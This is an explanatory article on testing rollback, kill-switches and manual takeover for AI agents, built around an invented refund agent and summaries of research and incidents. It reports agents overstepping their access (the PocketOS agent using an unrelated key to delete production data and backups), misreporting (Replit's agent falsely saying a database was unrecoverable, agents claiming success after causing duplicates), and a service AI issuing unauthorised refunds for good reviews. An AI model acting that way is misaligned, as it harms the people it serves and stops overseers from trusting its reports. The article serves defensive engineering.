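# Testing rollback and manual takeover for AI agents in production-like environments

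## What rollback and takeover tests are for

In a rollback and takeover test, an organisation deliberately makes an AI agent go wrong in a copy of its working systems. The aim is to find out whether staff can stop the agent, repair what it did and do its work themselves in the meantime. Emergency planners ran similar exercises for ordinary computer systems long before organisations used AI agents. Agents add a kind of failure in which the system works properly by every technical measure but still does the wrong thing.

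An agent here means an AI system, usually built on a language model, that plans steps and acts on other systems through tools. A tool is any software the agent may operate, such as a search of the order database or a request to a payment provider. A chatbot converses, whereas an agent can search files, use login keys and call outside services on a user's behalf, as Live Science explained in *'I violated every principle I was given'*. A chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it, but an agent has usually already acted by the time anybody reads about it.

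In this invented example, a retailer has handed its refund desk to an agent. When a customer asks for money back, the agent looks up the order, decides whether the shop's rules allow a refund, updates the customer's record, tells the payment provider to send the money to the customer's card, and emails the customer. It handles one case a minute. One afternoon the retailer installs a new version of the agent's instructions that leaves out the check that the goods have come back. The agent follows the new instructions for 40 minutes before anyone steps in.

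In those 40 minutes the agent handles 40 cases and wrongly approves a refund in every one. The payment provider has confirmed 37 of the refunds. The other 3 are in-flight actions, meaning that the agent has sent the requests but no confirmation has arrived, so nobody at the retailer knows whether the money has moved. The example leaves out valid refunds to keep the arithmetic easy. A real queue would include both kinds, and someone would have to separate them.

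### How this differs from an outage

In early September 2026 the services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI suffered overlapping disruptions of around two to three hours, according to ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*. Had the refund agent depended on one of those services, refunds would simply have stopped. Three hours at 60 cases an hour leaves 180 customers waiting, which is bad, but the retailer knows that it has a problem and can read the size of it off the length of the queue. Hardly any money has gone to the wrong people. ("Hardly any" because an outage can also strike between a request and its reply.)

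The faulty version produces no queue. Every request is well formed, the payment provider accepts it, and the email goes out on time, so automatic alarms may well not go off. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives two sample conditions for switching to manual work in *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*: an agent error rate above 50% for 15 minutes, or complete unavailability of the agent's infrastructure for 5 minutes. AWS intends its advice to cover agents that behave unexpectedly as well as agents that fail outright. But the refund agent's error rate is at most 3 in 40, or 7.5%, if "error" means a failed technical request, and 100% if it means a wrong decision. The retailer can only learn the second figure by checking the decisions against something else, such as the warehouse's list of returned goods.

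The fault is even harder to see because the agent's permissions are valid. The retailer authorized the agent to issue refunds, so the payment provider has no reason to reject one. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with cyber agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, describes an attacker who misuses a purchasing agent and leaves logs that look legitimate, which delays detection. A mistake in the agent's instructions also leaves logs that look legitimate.

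An agent's speed also matters, because the number of wrong actions is roughly its rate of work multiplied by the time until somebody stops it. An agent that issues 60 wrong refunds an hour will have issued 40 after 40 minutes, and one ten times as fast will have issued 400. Even 60 an hour is slow for software. In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. Wrong actions also leave much more to reverse than an outage does. Johnny Yu, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told ITPro that the new difficulty is catching such mistakes as they happen and reversing them without also reversing legitimate work from the same period.

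Something like the invented refund case has apparently happened. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, which summarises reporting by Barbara Booth for CNBC, describes a customer-service AI that granted unauthorised refunds to get positive reviews. The account is second-hand, so it shows little more than that the invented case is plausible.

### Three questions for one test

Rollback and takeover tests check whether people can stop the agent, undo its effects, and carry on the work without it. An organisation may be able to do any one of these and not the others.

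In a July notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) mentions mechanisms to interrupt or halt an agent's operations. In the refund example, a switch at the retailer's end keeps the agent from starting a 41st case but does not affect the three requests that have already left the retailer's systems.

How much of an agent's action people can undo depends mostly on where it took effect. The data-security company Rubrik has a "rewind" function that uses snapshots of a firm's systems to reverse an agent's unwanted changes to files, databases, configurations and code. Rubrik's Devvret Rishi warned, in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, that bank transfers and actions outside the firm are harder to reverse. The refund agent changes customer records inside the firm, but it also sends payments and emails outside it.

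A team can also have a working rollback without knowing it. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a database that Jason Lemkin, founder of the entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was working with, then falsely told him that it could not be restored. A Replit spokesman told IT Brew that saved checkpoints did bring the database back. One rehearsal beforehand would have shown Lemkin that he could restore it.

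Work keeps arriving while all this happens. Manual takeover is the transfer of an agent's work to people, from the decision to intervene until people are doing the work. AWS describes the aim as "a brief manual period rather than a prolonged outage", which requires the retailer to still have people who can judge a refund and log-ins that give them access to the right systems. Firms that automated the desk two years ago may no longer have either.

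A retailer could test these abilities on three separate days, pass each time, and still fail when it needs them together. Suppose one clerk starts on the waiting cases while another reverses the agent's mistakes. The first clerk opens the record of a customer whose refund is among the three unconfirmed ones, sees no confirmation, and sends the money again. If the first request did go through, the customer now has two refunds and was entitled to neither, even though both clerks followed their instructions. Only an exercise that includes stopping the agent, repairing its mistakes and doing its work manually in the same hour will reveal this kind of conflict.

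### Two meanings of rollback

"Rollback" can mean two things, and a plan that doesn't specify which can look more complete than it is. Effect rollback returns the outside world (records, files, payments) to an acceptable state after an agent has acted. Version rollback returns the agent itself, including its model, prompt, tools, settings and memory, to an earlier version known to work.

For the retailer, version rollback means restoring the old instructions, which include the check on returned goods. The 41st customer then gets the right answer, but the first 40 keep the money. With effect rollback alone, staff recover refunds one by one while the faulty agent issues another every minute. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners make separate recommendations for reverting to known-good agent behaviour and for reversibility after a task has run.

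The first definition includes the word "acceptable" because some effects can't be undone and others may not be worth undoing. Nobody can unsend an email, and the retailer might leave a very small refund alone if it decides that chasing the customer costs more than it brings in. Effect rollback therefore ends at a state the organisation has decided to accept, which need not be the state just before the fault.

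The hard part of the second definition is "known to work". A retailer can keep old copies of its own prompts and settings, but, as ITPro points out, it cannot restore a model that an outside company hosts. The latest saved copy may also contain the fault. Todd Thiemann of the research firm Omdia says that when attackers have tampered with an AI system's data, restoring the most recent backup can restore the tampering too. Because a language model can give different answers to the same input, Yu advises organisations to examine an AI system's outputs after a recovery, even if they have used the restored version before.

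### Terms from continuity planning

Business continuity is an organisation's ability to keep its essential processes going during and after a disruption. For example, a shop has it if staff can write receipts by hand when the tills break down. *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010) sets out the standard vocabulary for US government agencies and gives payroll and customer service as typical processes for a continuity plan to protect.

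Planners set two limits on the damage. The recovery time objective is the longest interruption of a process that the organisation has decided to accept. For example, an office might decide that it can go 36 hours without answering inquiries. The recovery point objective is the maximum amount of recent work, measured in time, that the organisation has decided it can lose. A shop that copies its order book every night and is willing to retype a day's orders has an objective of 24 hours.

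Definitions of the recovery time objective vary. Swanson and colleagues apply it to a single system resource, such as a server, and call the limit for the whole process "maximum tolerable downtime". The recovery time objective must normally be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime, because someone still has to process the backlog after the server comes back. With agents, it makes more sense to set the objective for the whole process, since a customer waiting for a refund does not care whether a machine or a clerk sends it.

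Neither objective fits the refund case very well. The refund desk stayed open and busy during the 40 bad minutes, so a clock that measures interruption would not start until staff switched the agent off. Switching it off is the right decision, but it causes an outage, which gives a manager who watches only availability a reason to hesitate.

The recovery point objective is misleading in another way. Suppose the retailer has set it at one hour and restores its customer database to a copy made just before the faulty version went live, which is well within the limit. The restoration removes the agent's 40 false entries, but also every new address and order that other people entered in the same 40 minutes. The 37 refunds still stand in the payment provider's books, but the retailer's own records no longer show them.

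Production is the live system that real customers use, such as a shop's website taking real orders. Staging, or a production-like environment, is a test copy that matches the live system in configuration, permissions, data shape and load but cannot affect real customers, such as a second copy of that website where staff place test orders with a test card. AWS places its full drills, in which operators carry out the manual procedures, outside production. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* likewise recommends simulating outages and unusual cases in realistic environments. A drill in production could require a retailer to send out 40 wrong refunds to learn whether it can get them back.

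### What the retailer has to find out

The retailer has to find out whether it can recall the 37 confirmed refunds or must ask the customers to return the money. It also has to find out what happened to the other 3 refunds and decide what to do about them in the meantime. Customers may already have emails promising a refund, and some will have spent the money, so somebody has to decide what the next email says and who signs it.

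Other questions concern the agent. Who noticed the fault, and was that person allowed to switch the agent off without finding a manager first? If the agent was stopped halfway through a case, the case may be marked "refunded" when no payment was made, or a payment may have been made but not recorded. The retailer also has to decide which earlier version to restore, and on what evidence.

Cases still come in at up to 60 an hour, and a clerk may need several minutes for each. The retailer has to work out how many clerks it needs, how soon they can start, and what they must know about the agent's last 40 minutes before they open their first case. Whoever scores the exercise also has to choose when to start timing. Starting at the first wrong refund adds 40 minutes to the result, compared with starting when somebody stepped in.

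### The order of a recovery

Swanson and colleagues divide a contingency plan into activation and notification, recovery, and reconstitution. Recovery from an agent's mistake follows roughly the same course, with more steps in the middle. Someone notices the fault and decides to intervene. Staff then stop the agent before counting the damage, because any count goes out of date within a minute while the agent still runs. They establish which actions took effect before reversing any, since reversing a payment that never went through creates a second error. Clerks can start on new cases as soon as the agent has stopped, provided they know which 40 customers to leave alone. The repair of records and payments follows the count and may take days. Meanwhile, other staff can restore the earlier version of the agent and test it in staging. The agent resumes work last, once the restored version has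 passed its checks and the clerks have told whoever restarts it which cases they have already settled.

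## Undoing what an agent has done

The refund agent changes its own context, which is the running text of instructions, tool results and earlier steps that the language model reads before choosing its next step. It also changes things outside itself, such as customer records, payments and emails. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) calls the context the epistemic state and everything outside the agent the world state. Staff can always cut the context back to an earlier point because it is only data, but whether they can restore the world state depends on what the agent did.

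Rolling back only the agent's context can make things worse. If the retailer deleted the last 40 minutes from that context and changed nothing else, the agent would continue with no trace of 37 payments that had already gone out.

### Four classes of action

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes by what it takes to undo them. An action a is reversible if it has an inverse, a second action a⁻¹ such that doing a and then a⁻¹ leaves the world as it was. Formally, exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id, where exec(a) is the change that a makes to the world, ∘ means "after", and id is no change. The other three classes cover actions that need no inverse or have none.

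| Class | Definition | Everyday example | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action does not change the world | Looking up a train time | Looking up an order |
| Reversible | A second action restores the earlier state exactly | Switching a light on, then off | Changing the status of an order |
| Compensable | No exact inverse exists, but a further action leads to an acceptable state | Cancelling a hotel room for a fee | Sending an email, then a correction |
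| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Shredding the only copy of a photograph | Paying a customer who has since vanished |

"Read-only" would be a better name for the first class, which Zhai and colleagues call "idempotent". Engineers normally call a request idempotent if sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. Setting an order's status to "refunded" meets that definition, even though it changes the order.

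Payments are hard to classify. Zhai and colleagues list a settled financial transaction as irreversible, but a refund is compensable if the payment provider can still recall it or the customer is willing to send it back. The retailer may not know whether a refund is compensable until it tries to recover the money.

Zhai and colleagues use these classes to compute a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's tools that fall in the first two classes. The refund agent can search orders, change records, send payments and send emails. Two of these four tools are read-only or reversible, so its ratio is 0.5. The ratio is a quick way to compare agents before deployment, but it ignores how often an agent uses each tool. An agent that looks up a hundred orders for every payment has the same ratio as one that looks up a single order. The ratio also gives a wrong payment the same weight as a wrong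 email.

They also prove that once an agent has taken a compensable action that turns out to be wrong, nobody can avoid the cost of compensating for it, however capable the model is. The proof follows directly from the definitions, so a retailer can't use it to work out which class a given payment belongs to. Their practical advice, which is to change the tools, is more useful. Suppose the payment provider offered to hold every refund for an hour. When staff stepped in after 40 minutes, the agent's first wrong refund would still be waiting, and they would have 20 minutes left to cancel it. The delay would make all 40 payments reversible without any improvement to the agent.

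Zhai and colleagues tested how far back a repair should go, using simulated tasks, such as planning an event, in which the user changed the request partway through and contradicted something the agent had already done. A selective method returned to the point just before the earliest conflicting action, while another method undid everything and started again. A second language model rated the quality of the results as nearly the same, at 3.07 out of 5 for the selective method and 3.17 for the restart. The restart discarded an average of 11.41 completed steps per run, against 0.78 for the selective method. The tools were simulated and labeled with their reversibility class, so the agent never had to learn by trying that an undo didn't work.

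### Restoring a snapshot

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment. To restore one, staff find the last snapshot taken before the agent's first wrong action, stop other people and programs from writing to the system, load the snapshot, and re-enter the legitimate work done since it was taken. They need to know exactly when the snapshot was taken and have a separate log of later changes to know what to re-enter.

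The main advantage of a snapshot is that staff can restore it without knowing what the agent did. Restoring it undoes every change made inside the copied system since the snapshot was taken, including damage that staff haven't noticed. It also undoes correct changes, and it doesn't reverse effects outside that system.

In the refund case, other staff and customers made 300 legitimate updates in the same 40 minutes, so a full restore would lose 7.5 good changes for every false entry it removed. The retailer can avoid this by restoring the old copy beside the live database and using it only for reference. *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide from the software and database hosting company Railway, describes two options. A volume backup goes back into the same database service, while point-in-time recovery uses a continuous archive of changes to build a second database containing the data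 as it stood at any chosen moment. Staff could compare the 40 affected records in the two databases and correct only those. The guide also includes a restore drill, on the grounds that a backup is unverified until someone has restored it.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets an agent return to an earlier snapshot when it concludes that it is stuck. Each time the model makes a decision, the software saves the agent's context together with the files in its workspace. When the agent chooses a snapshot, the software restores both and adds the agent's summary of what it learned from the failed attempt.

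Zhuang and colleagues tested rewinding on 82 engineering assignments, each with between 5 and 12 requirements that a program checked in order. After a failed submission, the agent was told only the first requirement it had missed. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the agent completed 62.2% of the assignments without rewinding and 87.8% when it could rewind. Two other agent programs built on the same model also improved, from 58.5% to 81.7% and from 67.1% to 82.9%. Zhuang and colleagues then took 50 failed runs and continued each one both with and without rewinding. Of these, 30% succeeded with rewinding and 8% without it.

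When the system restored only the context and left the files as they were, success fell to 43.9%, well below the 62.2% for the agent that never rewound. When it restored only the files, success was 65.9%, slightly above that baseline. Most of the benefit therefore depended on restoring both together.

One of the assignments shows why the restore point matters. The agent had to repair an astronomy software library and leave six deliberately malformed test files untouched, but it ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote them. When it continued from there, it made new malformed files that behaved correctly but did not match the originals. When it restarted from the beginning, it recovered the originals but lost its finished repairs, and none of its 26 restarts satisfied every requirement. When it rewound to just before the bad step, it recovered the files, kept the repairs and finished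 the assignment.

The note that the agent carries back can mislead it, because facts from the abandoned attempt may no longer hold after the restore. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) let their agent keep what it learned about how its environment works, but had it treat anything that depended on undone actions as history that needs rechecking. Their method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over the alternatives they compared it with.

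Both experiments test how well an agent recovers its own task. The agent made errors in its workspace, a checker or reviewer indicated that something was wrong, and the agent tried again. An organisation recovering from damage has no such checker for its refunds, and most of the damage is outside the workspace. AgentRewind restores only the files in the workspace. Zhuang and colleagues state that it can't undo network requests or calls to outside services, so it would not be able to undo the refund agent's payments and emails.

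### When the backups go too

Snapshots also fail if the agent can delete them. This happened at PocketOS, a car-rental software firm, on 24 April 2026. The fullest first-hand account of the damage is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the firm's founder, Jer Crane, published while the data were still missing.

According to Crane, a coding agent was doing a routine job in the firm's staging environment when it ran into a login problem. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which the hosting company Railway stored the firm's data. The agent searched for a login key and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that key to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions. Railway's system required no confirmation. In nine seconds, a single request deleted the production database and the backups,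 which Railway kept in the same volume.

The most recent backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental desks to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored the old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Newer clients were missing from PocketOS's database but remained in the payment company's system, which kept billing them. Crane expected that mismatch to take weeks to fix. The refund case has the same problem on a smaller scale.

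More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab later wrote in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company had recovered the database and that the customer had "all their data" back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduced a post of 27 April in which Crane confirmed the recovery, and described the data as restored "apparently in full". The recovery came about three days after the deletion. Crane's confirmation is good evidence that the data came back, but the claim that nothing was missing rests mainly on Railway, which had a reputation to protect.

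Crane believed that the backups had vanished with the volume, as Railway's documentation led him to expect. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion had made them look unavailable in the control panel, and that Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site. Either way, if PocketOS had rehearsed this failure the week before, it would have had to count the data as lost. Another customer had lost a database on 13 April through the same kind of request, and in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

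At the time, a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's control panel had 48 hours to undo it. The same deletion sent by a program took effect at once, and customers had no apparent way to reverse it. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by program (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). Staff now have two days to notice a deletion before it becomes permanent, which is ample for a missing database but might be too short for a rarely used archive.

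### Applying recorded inverses

Railway's delay makes deletions reversible. Smaller changes can also be reversed if staff log each change the agent makes and then undo them one by one, starting with the latest. The log needs to record the item affected, its values before and after, the time, and the change's place in the sequence. The value before is easy to forget. If the refund agent's log contains only "set status to refunded", staff can't tell from it whether the order was previously "delivered" or "in dispute".

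This method leaves the 300 legitimate updates alone because it reverses only the agent's changes. It fails when someone else has since changed the same item. Suppose the agent marked an order "refunded" at 2:10 and a clerk changed it to "under investigation" at 2:25. Restoring the status from before 2:10 would erase the clerk's work. Staff should check that each item still has the value the agent left, and look into any that doesn't. Reversing a change also doesn't reverse its knock-on effects. If the "refunded" status caused a second program to deduct the customer's loyalty points, changing the status back won't return the points.

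*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses recorded inverses in a group of agents that repair cloud systems. One agent detects a failure, one diagnoses it, one tries a repair, and an undo agent reverses the repair if it makes matters worse. The undo agent mechanically reverses a stack of recorded changes, starting with the most recent. The system allows a change only if it has an undo. It refuses destructive actions or replaces them with milder ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

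To decide whether a repair has helped, the software calculates a severity score for a state s:

μ(s) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|

A is the set of active alerts, V is the set of broken service promises, L is the set of unavailable machines, and the w's are weights. A repair may contain up to 20 commands, and the score may rise while they run. At the end, the software keeps the repair if the score is no higher than it was at the start, and otherwise undoes all of it. In one example from Chen and colleagues, moving work between machines takes the score from 12 to 18 and then to 9, so the software keeps the repair. In another, a faulty update raises the score from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

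Chen and colleagues prove that under this rule the score is never higher after a repair than before it. The proof assumes that undo works perfectly and that only one agent can change the system at a time. The second assumption would be a problem for the retailer, because it rules out activity like the 300 legitimate updates. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult in practice, particularly for state inside individual applications and interactions with outside systems.

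On two collections of cloud-repair problems, STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier repair agents, using the older models GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3. Of the systems described here, it comes closest to an organisation's recovery from damage, because the agents start with a broken system and have to repair it. But the undo function only reverses the agents' own failed repairs, and no staff take part. The severity score would also fail to detect the refund fault. Forty wrong refunds raise no alerts, break no service promises and put no machines out of action, so the score would stay at zero and the software would not undo any of them.

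### Compensating in reverse order

When an action has no exact inverse, staff need a compensating action. The standard way to organise several of them is the saga pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987 for long-running database work. A saga splits a job into steps and pairs each step with a compensation. If step 4 fails, the system runs the compensations for steps 3, 2 and 1, in that order. For example, a traveller who books a flight, then a hotel, and then can't get a rental car would cancel the hotel first and the flight second.

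Undoing actions in reverse order protects steps that depend on one another. A hotel booking may depend on the flight, so the traveller cancels the hotel first, while the flight details are still valid. The algorithm Zhai and colleagues published reverses actions from the earliest to the latest, which is safe only if no later action depends on an earlier one.

Before the job starts, someone has to write down the compensation for each step, its deadline and what it costs. While the job runs, the system must store the details the compensation will need, such as a booking number or a payment reference. During the repair, it must also record which compensations have succeeded, because a compensation is itself an action that can fail. Even if they all succeed, the traveller again has no trip and has paid two cancellation fees.

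A person may have access to compensations that an agent does not. In an Australian case of August 2026, an agent could not reverse an action it had taken on a gym booking. A person might telephone the gym, but an agent whose only tool is a booking page cannot. A team that lists compensations should note who can carry out each one and through which channel.

A saga normally starts compensating when a step fails, but every step of the 37 refunds succeeded. Someone therefore has to notice that the decisions were wrong and trigger the compensation.

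### Refusing what cannot be undone

An organisation can also try to avoid this situation by checking that an action can be undone before the agent takes it. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built such a gate in *POLAR*. A person first records, for each tool, which other tool could reverse it and how completely. When the agent proposes an action, the gate searches these entries for a sequence of steps that would undo it and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores close to 1. A compensation scores lower the more it leaves unrestored, so an entry with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855. An irreversible action or an effect on an outside party scores 0. The sequence takes the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the gate blocks the action if that score is below 0.80.

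Kang and colleagues tried the gate with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. It raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most models got worse on the shop tasks. The score of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The gate blocked returns of delivered goods more often than any other action, 150 times for that model alone. Returns are common in shops, so many of those requests may well have been legitimate.

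Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search for inverses. In a separate run, Kang and colleagues accepted only exact inverses. The airline's list contained none, so the gate refused nearly every change, yet the score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. They conclude that they have not shown any benefit beyond that of caution alone. The gate also never carried out the undo sequences it found, so the experiment did not test whether an agent could recover its task or an organisation could recover from damage. The result is a warning for the retailer, because every refund sends money to an outside party and a gate that blocks all such actions would block every refund.

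### Undoing the 37 refunds

The retailer therefore has to repair three kinds of effect, and each can be undone to a different extent. It sets aside the 3 unconfirmed refunds until someone has checked the payment provider's records.

Staff should not restore the customer records until the refunded money is back, even though these records look easiest to fix. Staff have the old values, either in the agent's log or in a copy of the database from before the fault, and could set all 37 orders back to "delivered, not refunded". But that entry would be false while the money is still out, and a clerk who sees no refund on the record may issue another. For now, staff should mark the orders with something like "refunded in error, repayment requested".

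Staff can only compensate for the payments. They use a recall if the provider still allows one, and otherwise have to ask each customer to send the money back. Even a successful repayment leaves two entries on the customer's bank statement and possibly a fee for somebody. Some customers may also post the goods back the next day, which would make the refund due after all. A sensible request would let customers return either the goods or the money.

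The emails can only be corrected. The agent updated the record, sent the payment, and then emailed the customer, so a strict saga, which undoes steps in reverse order, would start with a correction email. But staff can't write a truthful one until they know whether the provider will recall the payment or the customer has to act, and if they write sooner, they will probably have to write again. It is better to decide how the money will be returned, send one email explaining this, recover the money, and correct the record last. Recovering the payment before correcting the record follows the saga's order and prevents a double refund.

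Suppose after two weeks 31 customers have returned the money, 4 have returned the goods and 2 have not replied. The retailer writes off the refunds to those 2 as not worth chasing. All 300 legitimate updates are still in the database, and every record matches what happened to the money. The effect rollback is then complete, even though 2 customers have kept refunds they weren't owed and all 37 know that the shop made a mistake.

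## Stopping and restarting an agent safely

After 40 minutes, someone at the retailer presses the stop button. If the button only ends the program that runs the refund agent, refunds may keep going out, because other software can still act in the agent's name. Staff have to stop all of that software, and they shouldn't restart the agent until they know what happened to the requests that were under way.

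### What a stop has to reach

The running process is the program that passes cases to the language model and carries out the tool calls the model proposes. Ending the process prevents a 41st case only if it stays off. Hosting systems commonly restart a program that has stopped, so staff also have to switch off the automatic restart.

Staff also have to choose between ending the agent's process immediately and letting it finish its current case. An immediate stop can leave an order marked "refunded" when no payment was made. Letting the agent finish keeps the records consistent but sends another wrong refund. In this example, the half-finished case is the smaller problem, provided staff can find it afterwards.

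An agent may have passed some of its work to sub-agents, which it starts for limited jobs. Each may run in its own process with its own copy of the faulty instructions, so ending the main agent's process may not stop them. The retailer needs a list of running sub-agents that it can still read when the main agent is off.

Queued jobs wait for a free machine, and scheduled jobs wait for a set time. Suppose the retailer runs a job every hour that resends any refund without a confirmation. If staff stop the agent at 2:40 but forget to stop this job, it will resend the three unconfirmed refunds at 3:00. Connection software can also resend a refund within seconds, because it often retries failed requests without notifying the model. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, added such automatic retries to agents working with simulated services that sometimes failed. The share of runs in which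 every required action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

An agent's credentials, the keys and log-ins that let it use other systems, usually remain valid after its process ends, so a forgotten sub-agent can go on using them. If staff revoke the agent's key at the payment provider, the provider rejects any new request made with it, wherever the request comes from. Revoking the key doesn't recall payments the provider has already accepted, and it locks staff out if they use the same key to look payments up. The agent and staff should therefore have separate keys, and the staff key should be read-only. Separate keys would not have stopped the agent at PocketOS, which used a key it had found in an unrelated file.

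To test the stop, the retailer should watch the simulated payment provider as well as the agent's control panel. If any refund request leaves the retailer's systems after the stop, staff missed something.

### Why a missing reply proves nothing

The retailer sent the three in-flight refund requests before the stop. For each one, the provider may never have received the request, may have paid the refund without its reply reaching the retailer, or may still have the request in a queue. The retailer can't tell which happened, because it gets no reply in any of these cases.

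If an agent repeats a payment that went through, the customer gets the money twice, and if it wrongly assumes a payment succeeded, the customer gets nothing. The retailer's problem is slightly different because it never owed these refunds. If staff wrongly assume the payments succeeded, they may ask customers to return money that never arrived. If they wrongly assume the payments failed, they won't ask for the money back, and they may pay those customers again when the goods come back.

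Li proves that an agent can't safely decide whether to resend a timed-out payment request just by checking the provider's records, because a request that is still on its way won't appear there yet. Suppose a request times out at time t₀, and a completed payment takes a further time λ to appear in the records. If the request was lost, the agent has to resend it by some time t₀ + T, or the job never gets done. Now suppose the request is only slow and takes effect after a delay δ, where δ > T + λ. Every check up to t₀ + T gives the same empty result as if the request had been lost, so the agent resends it and both payments go through. If the provider guarantees a maximum delay Δ, the agent can safely wait until t₀ + Δ + λ and then check. Without that guarantee, no waiting time is long enough to rule out a duplicate payment.

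Li tested nine recent models in 25,930 runs. When an action had taken effect and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models almost always checked before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still in flight, the same models duplicated it in 56% of runs. In another experiment, with delays from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited an hour before checking got 84% of runs right and took an average of 50 simulated minutes per run.

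An unreliable check can be worse than no check. Agents duplicated 13% of the actions they had no way to look up, compared with 28% of those they could look up in records that were always current. When they had no lookup, the strongest models usually asked a simulated human operator, who knew the answer. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had caused a duplicate, so the retailer can't rely on the refund agent's own report to determine what happened.

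### Ledger, identifier, idempotency, reconciliation

The usual remedy has four parts, and each depends on the one before it.

An action ledger is a lasting record, kept outside the agent, of every action the agent is about to take. The software writes an entry before it sends each request and updates it when the reply arrives. A refund entry might contain the order number, customer, amount, time and a status such as "sent" or "confirmed". If the software wrote entries only after a reply, the three unanswered refunds would be missing. Because it writes them beforehand, staff can list those refunds at once, though they can't tell from the ledger whether the money moved.

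Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested in *UndoBench* how much a local journal helps on its own. They ran two small open models on 12 business tasks and cut off the reply after an action had taken effect. Agents that simply retried caused duplicates in 53.3% of trials. Adding a local journal, without access to the target's records, lowered this only to 51.7%.

Each action also needs an identifier that stays the same on every attempt, such as "refund-order-1042". Ordinary software usually resends an identical request, but Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a language model generates the request afresh and may change its content or form. An identifier calculated from the wording could then change too, so it is safer for the surrounding software to assign one based on the order and the intended action. In Li's experiment, some agents chose a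 new identifier for a retry, such as the old one with "-retry1" added. This happened in two retries of requests that were still in flight, and both produced duplicates. None of the 432 retries that kept the original identifier produced a duplicate.

Idempotency at the target means that the payment provider stores the identifier with the result of the first request. If the same identifier arrives again, the provider returns that result without moving more money. In Li's simulated billing service, reusing an identifier with a different amount produced an error. When Li made every service idempotent, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

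The retailer relies on each target to check action identifiers, because it can't add that check itself. Sah and colleagues attached an identifier to every action that changed something, but duplicates still occurred in 45.4% of trials because only three of the 12 targets checked the identifiers. Those three had no duplicates.

Reconciliation means checking the target system's records to find out which actions took effect. Staff or software look up each open ledger entry's identifier at the provider and record "happened", "did not happen" or "unknown". An unknown entry stays open until there is better evidence.

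Engineers often skip this lookup and resend the request with the same identifier, since the reply will show the result. That works when the action was right. In the refund case, if the original request had failed, resending it would pay a refund the retailer doesn't owe, so staff have to do the lookup first.

### Testing the four parts together

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, November 2026), a single-author preprint, tested these parts in one program that carries out an agent's actions. The full version checked authorization before acting, kept a ledger, gave actions stable identifiers that the target recognised, reconciled after crashes, and saved a sealed record of each action as evidence. Xu caused ten kinds of failure and compared the full version with three simpler versions and three that each lacked one part or group of parts.

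| Failure | What Xu looked for |
|---|---|
| Invalid or outdated authorization | Unauthorized actions |
| Crash just after the ledger entry | Lost actions, recovery |
| Crash with the action in flight but not yet carried out | Lost actions, recovery |
| Lost or delayed reply after the action | Duplicates, unclear outcomes, recovery |
| Crash after the action but before the ledger recorded it as complete | Actions with no final ledger entry |
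| Error while saving the evidence | Missing or damaged evidence |
| Error while marking the ledger entry complete | Actions with no final ledger entry, recovery |
| Pause, resume or hard stop | Wrongly blocked actions, recovery |
| The same request arriving again | Duplicates |
| Tampering with the evidence | Detection, false alarms |

Xu collected 96 responses from two models to 24 invented cases and replayed them in every version, so no model ran during the trials. Each action added an alert, created or updated a ticket, or changed the status of a case. A separate record at the target counted the actions that actually happened. Xu ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux, and the main comparisons gave the same counts on both.

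In the trials with crashes or repeated requests, the full version repeated 0 of 200 actions, while each simpler version repeated 117 of 200. This is unsurprising, because the simpler versions had nothing designed to prevent repeats. In a later set of trials with lost or delayed replies, the full version repeated 0 of 100 actions, compared with 66 of 100 for the simpler versions. The 34 actions they didn't repeat were all changes of case status, which the target allowed only if the case still had the expected earlier status. A provider that can't recognise identifiers might offer a similar condition, such as "refund only if this order has no refund yet".

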